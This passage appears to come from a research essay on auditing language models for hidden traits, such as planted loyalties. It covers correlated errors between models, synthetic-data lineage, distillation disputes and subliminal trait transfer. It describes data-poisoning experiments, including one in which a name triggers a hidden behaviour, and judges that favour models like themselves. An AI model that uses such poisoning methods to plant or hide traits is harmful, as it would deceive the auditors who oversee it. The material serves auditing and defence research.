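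Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied similarity on a larger scale, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM provided 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face provided 349 models' answers to 12,032. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models had answered wrongly and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

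| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both models were wrong | Agreement if they chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

The researchers also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. When the models' ratings differed from human ratings, they again tended to differ in the same way.

On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer or an architecture each raised agreement by about 7 percentage points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. An auditor who chose a rival company's best model as the second base might therefore get less independence than they would expect from its separate origin.

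In one HELM pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. Such close agreement could mean the models have an undisclosed connection. A test of their weights could confirm or rule that out, if both companies allowed it.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than they would by choosing at random. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and some answer keys contain mistakes, so good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. Either problem could make accurate models look more alike than they are. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter standard that accounts for how often each model picks each wrong option. GPT-4.1 and several Claude models still shared some confident errors on difficult science questions.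 But the comparison covered only 46 questions, and at least one result was not statistically significant.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. In its simplest form, it is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time should both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If two models with that accuracy are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign and doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

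Goel's group applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to an architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to make models more diverse, so a different design may add less independence than an auditor would hope.

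Similarity also matters when the auditor uses a language model to compare students. Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. A judge that shares a bias with one of the students might likewise fail to report that bias.

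More recent models are no less alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to decide which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time on the main dataset. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for item difficulty barely changed the correlation among the frontier models.

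In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### The same metaphor from different companies

Hidden traits are often preferences, and exam mistakes are a poor guide to those. Open-ended questions are a better guide because they have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models requests such as "Write a metaphor about time" and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. For the models they studied in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers was 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.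 Jiang and colleagues couldn't identify the cause because the companies keep their training details private, but the researchers suggest shared data sources or text written by other models as possible causes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that these figures exaggerate the effect. The original study used answers to unrelated requests as its reference point, but two answers to the same request will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer's group found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still exceeded the study's main similarity threshold. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests.

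Even the critics' data contains a shared preference. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models built by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% compared time to a river. People might favour that comparison too. But if an old model had passed on a tendency to make it, a student built from almost any other company's model would probably have the same tendency, and the auditor would see nothing unusual.

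### What correlation costs

The cost is easiest to see with one flaw and two bases. Let p be the probability that each base has the flaw and ρ the correlation between them. The probability that both have it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each base has a 10% chance of having the flaw and the bases are independent, both have it 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

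The auditor is mainly concerned with cases where the old base has the flaw. In those cases, the second base also has it 10% of the time if the two are independent, but 55% of the time if their correlation is 0.5. Even with perfect tests, the comparison could therefore expose 90% of these flaws under independence, but only 45% at that correlation.

Adding similar bases doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues express the value of n correlated judges as an equivalent number of independent ones:

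n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The three frontier judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges by this formula. At a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to 1.8, and adding more can never raise that above two. The formula describes how much averaging the judges' verdicts reduces uncertainty, so it shows how little another similar model can add. It doesn't give the chance that all the judges share a particular flaw.

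Models of different sorts can have less correlated errors. When Hossain's group paired frontier judges with small open models, the average correlation between their errors was only 0.07, partly because a judge that errs often can't closely match one that rarely errs. But on a second dataset, where the two kinds of judge were about equally accurate, adding the open models still lowered the average correlation from 0.41 to 0.25. An auditor might therefore learn more from a small or old base model than from a rival company's latest model, as long as the small or old one can learn the task.

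The check also needs only one base that differs, not a majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. An auditor who investigated every disagreement could benefit from a single correct model that was outvoted, but would also have to investigate many cases in which the model that disagreed was wrong.

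### From shared mistakes to shared traits

Correlated errors show that separately trained models aren't independent in general. But they aren't a measure of the correlation for hidden traits, so the 0.56 correlation from frontier judges doesn't belong in the formula for two flawed bases.

Most of the models in these studies were finished products, not base models. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so some of the similarity probably arises after pretraining, and the base models may be less alike than the finished products.

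Errors also reflect what models already do, whereas inheritance depends on how their weights change when they train on an old model's text. Models can be similar in one respect but not the other. Pythia models with different seeds agree on many exam questions, yet animal preferences passed between them through number lists far more weakly than between copies of one model. Two bases with very different exam results might still both link the same numbers to cats. A direct measurement would plant many traits in a teacher, train students on several bases, and count how often the same trait reached more than one student. Tang and colleagues came closest to this, with a handful of animals, trees and colours.

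Whether two models share a trait also depends on where the trait came from. Web text could give two companies' base models the same political slant, and correlated errors are a reason to take that possibility seriously. But if an employee plants a secret loyalty in one company's model after pretraining, there is no reason to expect it in a rival's model just because the two fail the same exam questions, unless the rival also trains on the first model's text.

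## How far has synthetic data tied model lineages together?

A loyalty planted in one company's model could reach a rival's model if the rival trains on text the first model generated. Training on other models' text is common enough that a model's lineage now has to include the models that generated its training text as well as any that supplied its weights. A test of weights can't detect an ancestor that contributed only text.

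Synthetic data, which is text generated by models, gets into training by four routes. People post chatbot answers online, where crawlers collect them. Developers use a few teacher models to rewrite or generate whole corpora. Companies train on answers from a competitor's model, and they also reuse the output of their own earlier models.

### Chatbot text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimated how many contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022 and about 24% in August 2026. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred most widely linked domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive.

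These figures count pages rather than words, and they include pages that a model only edited. Many chatbots contributed, so any one chatbot's share of web text must be much smaller than 24%.

Developers can train on such text without meaning to. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 base model only on web pages and e-books and deliberately added no synthetic data. But its researchers noticed that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and they accept that the model may have learned from those models indirectly.

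### A few teachers behind many corpora

Most deliberate use of synthetic text in pretraining begins with real web pages. A teacher model rewrites each page, perhaps as a clearer article or a set of questions and answers, which gives the developer more good text than the web supplies. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA used one model from Alibaba, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for all its rephrasing of web text. One step, which rewrote pages from 110 crawls, produced 2.1 trillion new tokens, or about 8% of the model's 25-trillion-token pretraining run if each was used once. Other Qwen3 models wrote code and science problems, Microsoft's Phi-4 cleaned up 428 billion tokens of web pages about programming, and DeepSeek-R1 answered mathematics and coding questions.

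Other developers besides NVIDIA do this too. For the model in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text.

Other developers save synthetic data for the end of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a first stage of about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and encyclopedia articles. A stage called midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens chosen to improve particular skills. Sources that the developers label as synthetic supply about 57 billion of those tokens, which is more than half of midtraining but only about 1% of all the text. The teachers include Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and several OpenAI models. Olmo 3 also reuses a mathematics collection made for its predecessor, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among the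 models that wrote that collection.

Licences may be one reason Qwen appears so often. The Olmo team found that a collection of mathematics pages rewritten by Llama improved their model, but the collection's licence carried extra restrictions. So they had Qwen3 rewrite the same source pages with the same prompt.

Once a developer publishes a synthetic collection, others build on it. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe Soofi S, which a German consortium trained in Munich. Its weights come from its own pretraining run, but half of the text assembled for the first phase came from NVIDIA's Nemotron web collections, which combine original pages with rephrased ones. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went through midtraining on Olmo 3's mix. Part of the resulting family tree looks like this:

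```
Qwen3 (Alibaba)
├── Nemotron data collections (NVIDIA)
│   ├── Nemotron 3 Nano
│   └── Soofi S
└── Dolmino midtraining mix (Allen Institute for AI)
    ├── Olmo 3
    └── Instella-MoE
```

The four models at the ends of the branches have separate weights, but all of them were trained on text generated by Qwen3. The branches also share other data. Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes 5 billion tokens of NVIDIA's synthetic questions and answers, and some of Soofi S's training code came from the Dolmino pool. Qwen models generated far more text for the Nemotron collections (trillions of tokens) than for Olmo 3 (tens of billions at most).

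### Training on a competitor's answers

Developers usually name their teacher models when they have nothing to hide. Companies that copy a competitor's model against its terms of service have good reason not to name it, so most of the evidence of this copying comes from the companies that say they were copied.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within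 24 hours. DeepSeek used some of its prompts to have Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way could pick up Claude's preferences without training on any text Claude wrote.

In February 2026, OpenAI similarly told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest model output, according to Just Security. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September. By then, Anthropic had also made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, in a letter seen by Reuters. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote a former research director at the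 Chinese company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology.

Governments joined the dispute that month, when US agencies issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

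Anthropic's account is specific, and the sudden move to its new model is hard to explain as ordinary customer traffic. But Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. The logs also record only what Claude sent, so they can't establish what the laboratories trained on. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

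Even if the laboratories used all 16 million exchanges, that would be a small amount of data for pretraining. Assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total is 16 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of Nemotron 3 Nano's pretraining run. It would be a substantial amount for fine-tuning, since many experiments on hidden traits used only 10,000 examples.

Outsiders sometimes try to infer distillation from a model that misstates who made it. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) includes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 described itself as an AI developed by OpenAI, after a role-playing prompt designed to get past its usual behaviour. This is weak evidence of deliberate copying. The web is full of chatbot answers that mention OpenAI, and DeepSeek's researchers had found such answers in their crawled pages, so the model could have learned the phrase there. At most, a wrong name suggests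 that another model's text got into the training data. A correct name is no better as evidence against copying, because a developer can teach a model its proper name with a few examples.

### A developer's own earlier models

Developers can reuse their own models without secrecy or anyone's permission. Anthropic notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their models into smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek built R1 through several rounds of training on the V3 base, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that several of those rounds relied heavily on text generated in earlier ones. It adds that few details of the exact data are public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the text came from earlier versions.

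This route is the most likely of the four to carry private patterns, because teacher and student often have the same base, as the successive versions of R1 did. It is also the route for which a developer would want an independent base. The other three matter mainly because they can make the supposedly independent base less independent.

### What shared text does to the check

Suppose an auditor suspects that a Qwen model favours a certain politician and chooses Nemotron 3 Nano as the second base. The two models have separate weights, but Nemotron's pretraining data includes pages that Qwen3 rephrased. If the rephrasing made those pages slightly more favourable to the politician, the second base may have acquired the same bias in pretraining. Both students would then praise the politician, and comparing them would not reveal the bias.

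A less obvious danger is that the second base may lack the trait but still have learned to respond to the suspect family's patterns. A base trained on trillions of tokens generated by Qwen may link words and numbers in some of the ways Qwen does. Text from a suspect Qwen model would then push both students in the same direction, and the second base would pick up a pattern that only a Qwen base should pick up.

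A little evidence comes from an experiment with a different purpose. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo-3 on number lists from Qwen2.5, and Qwen2.5 on lists from OLMo-3, animal preferences hardly passed in either direction, even though OLMo-3 had already trained on text from Qwen2.5 in midtraining. A small amount of a teacher's text doesn't seem enough to make a base receptive to that teacher's number patterns. But all the synthetic text in OLMo-3's midtraining was only about 1% of its total, so the result is weak evidence about a base like Nemotron 3 Nano, which trained on far more text from Qwen.

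Whether shared synthetic data weakens the check also depends on when the trait arose. If Qwen3 had a bias when it generated the shared collections, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano could both have inherited it, and neither could be used to detect it in the other. If someone planted a loyalty in Olmo 3 after midtraining, the shared data would not make Nemotron 3 Nano less useful as a check for it.

An auditor can choose a base whose developers finished collecting data before the suspect model existed, since that base cannot have learned from the suspect's text. It might still have learned from the suspect's ancestors, so if the trait could be older than the suspect, the auditor would need a base with even older data.

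### Hidden traits at low concentrations

No published experiment seems to have tested hidden transfer when the teacher's text is as diluted as it is in pretraining, where it may be a small fraction of trillions of tokens. The available evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments in which the teacher and student share a base model.

In the dilution experiments by Hu and colleagues, students acquired less of the teacher's animal preference as the share of neutral number lists grew. If this pattern always held, a trait spread thinly through a web-sized corpus might have little effect.

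*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding ordinary data can strengthen the transfer of a trait. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on those lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect. Neither did training on twenty times as many lists from the German teacher, which produced at most 4% German answers.

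Clarke's group explains this with a simple regression model. Every example in the first data set has both the number task and the name Michael, so training can't determine which of them goes with German and tends to link it to the task. The ordinary lists contain the task without any trace of German, which leaves the name as the only remaining explanation. The student then learns a rule about Michael that it couldn't have learned from the suspect lists alone.

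The lists from the German teacher made up less than 5% of that mixture. Rephrased pages from a single Qwen model might make up 8% of Nemotron 3 Nano's corpus, so the proportions in real corpora can be close to those in experiments. The experiment was otherwise unlike pretraining. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones, and adding unrelated instructions weakened it, whereas most of a pretraining corpus is unrelated to any particular teacher's text. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples and disappeared when the researchers removed the name from the lists.

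The amount of text a model contributes may matter as well as its share of the corpus. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) varied the number of examples from a misaligned teacher between 100 and 8,000, but didn't mix them into a large neutral corpus. A set of 10,000 number lists contains about half a million tokens, assuming 50 tokens per list. A model that wrote 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would contribute 100 billion. A faint signal could add up over that much text, or the rest of the corpus could swamp it.

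Researchers could begin to settle this with a small experiment, pretraining several small base models on mixtures in which a teacher with a known preference wrote 0%, 1% or 10% of the text. They would then measure whether each base model had the preference and whether it had become more responsive to that teacher's number lists. The second measurement matters more to an auditor because questioning the base model would not reveal that change.

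### Cleaner bases and what they cost

Removing all synthetic text would not stop hidden traits from passing between base models. Tang and colleagues found that animal preferences passed between Pythia models with separate weights, even though these models were trained on the Pile, a corpus compiled in 2020, before chatbot text spread across the web. Training on the same human-written text was apparently enough to give them some associations in common. Removing synthetic text can keep out traits from earlier chatbots, but the associations that any model would learn from web text will remain.

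The most direct remedy is to pretrain the second base on text from before 2022. Common Crawl keeps dated snapshots, so a developer can leave out the later ones. Removing AI text from recent snapshots is less reliable. One detector that Visokay and colleagues evaluated caught only about 15% of the AI-generated text in a test on languages other than English. Detectors that are good enough to estimate the share of AI text across millions of pages will still misclassify many individual pages.

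An old corpus leaves out recent events, newer programming tools, and the synthetic data that developers now use to improve reasoning. Nobody seems to have trained two otherwise identical large models to measure how much these omissions weaken a model overall, but reports on individual data sets give some idea. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), adding synthetic questions and answers to a 100-billion-token training run raised the score on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Average coding scores rose by only about two points, and mathematics scores barely changed. Another collection raised accuracy on legal tasks from 64.6% to 74.7%.

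These gains probably overstate how much general ability a model would lose without synthetic data. NVIDIA generated the science and coding questions from the training questions of public benchmarks, so the model practised on much the same kinds of task as those in the test. Synthetic text also isn't always better than natural text. The Olmo 3 team tried five kinds of synthetic text from an NVIDIA collection and rejected four because they did worse than natural web pages. DeepSeek added no synthetic data deliberately when training its V3 base, which supported a strong reasoning model, although the training data included any chatbot answers that were in the crawl.

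Keeping provenance records reduces capability much less, because developers don't have to give anything up. Licences already create some of these records. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA data set with text from Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that data becomes subject to requirements in both companies' licences, so an auditor can identify the teacher models from the paperwork. The main drawback of fuller records is commercial, since developers would have to reveal how they make their data.

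Records can list only what a developer knows and is willing to admit. They would omit the OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's crawled pages until somebody looked for them. They might also omit conversations bought from third parties. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct collection. A laboratory that had used fraudulent accounts would be very unlikely to disclose them in its technical report.

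Good documentation does not make a base independent. Soofi S is among the best-documented models of its size. Its developers list every source, and others could reconstruct about 99% of its data. Those records show that it would be a poor second base for checking a Qwen model. The auditor has to read the records and then choose a base with different teachers or no teachers.

Training only on documented data therefore helps most when the documentation rules out synthetic text. A base model pretrained on openly licensed books and public records could meet that standard if its developers also excluded model-written text. A cheaper compromise is an Olmo 3 checkpoint saved before midtraining. Its training data would include no large collections of synthetic exercises, and its web pages date from 2024 or earlier. The growth rates that Visokay's group reported imply that about 11% of web pages contained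 AI text in January 2025. The share in Olmo 3's pages should be lower because most of the snapshots are older. An auditor who used this checkpoint would give up the improvement in mathematics and coding from midtraining.

An auditor can give up synthetic data much more easily than a company that means to release the successor, because a base used only for comparison doesn't have to compete with other models. The company's rivals use all the synthetic data they can get. ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.
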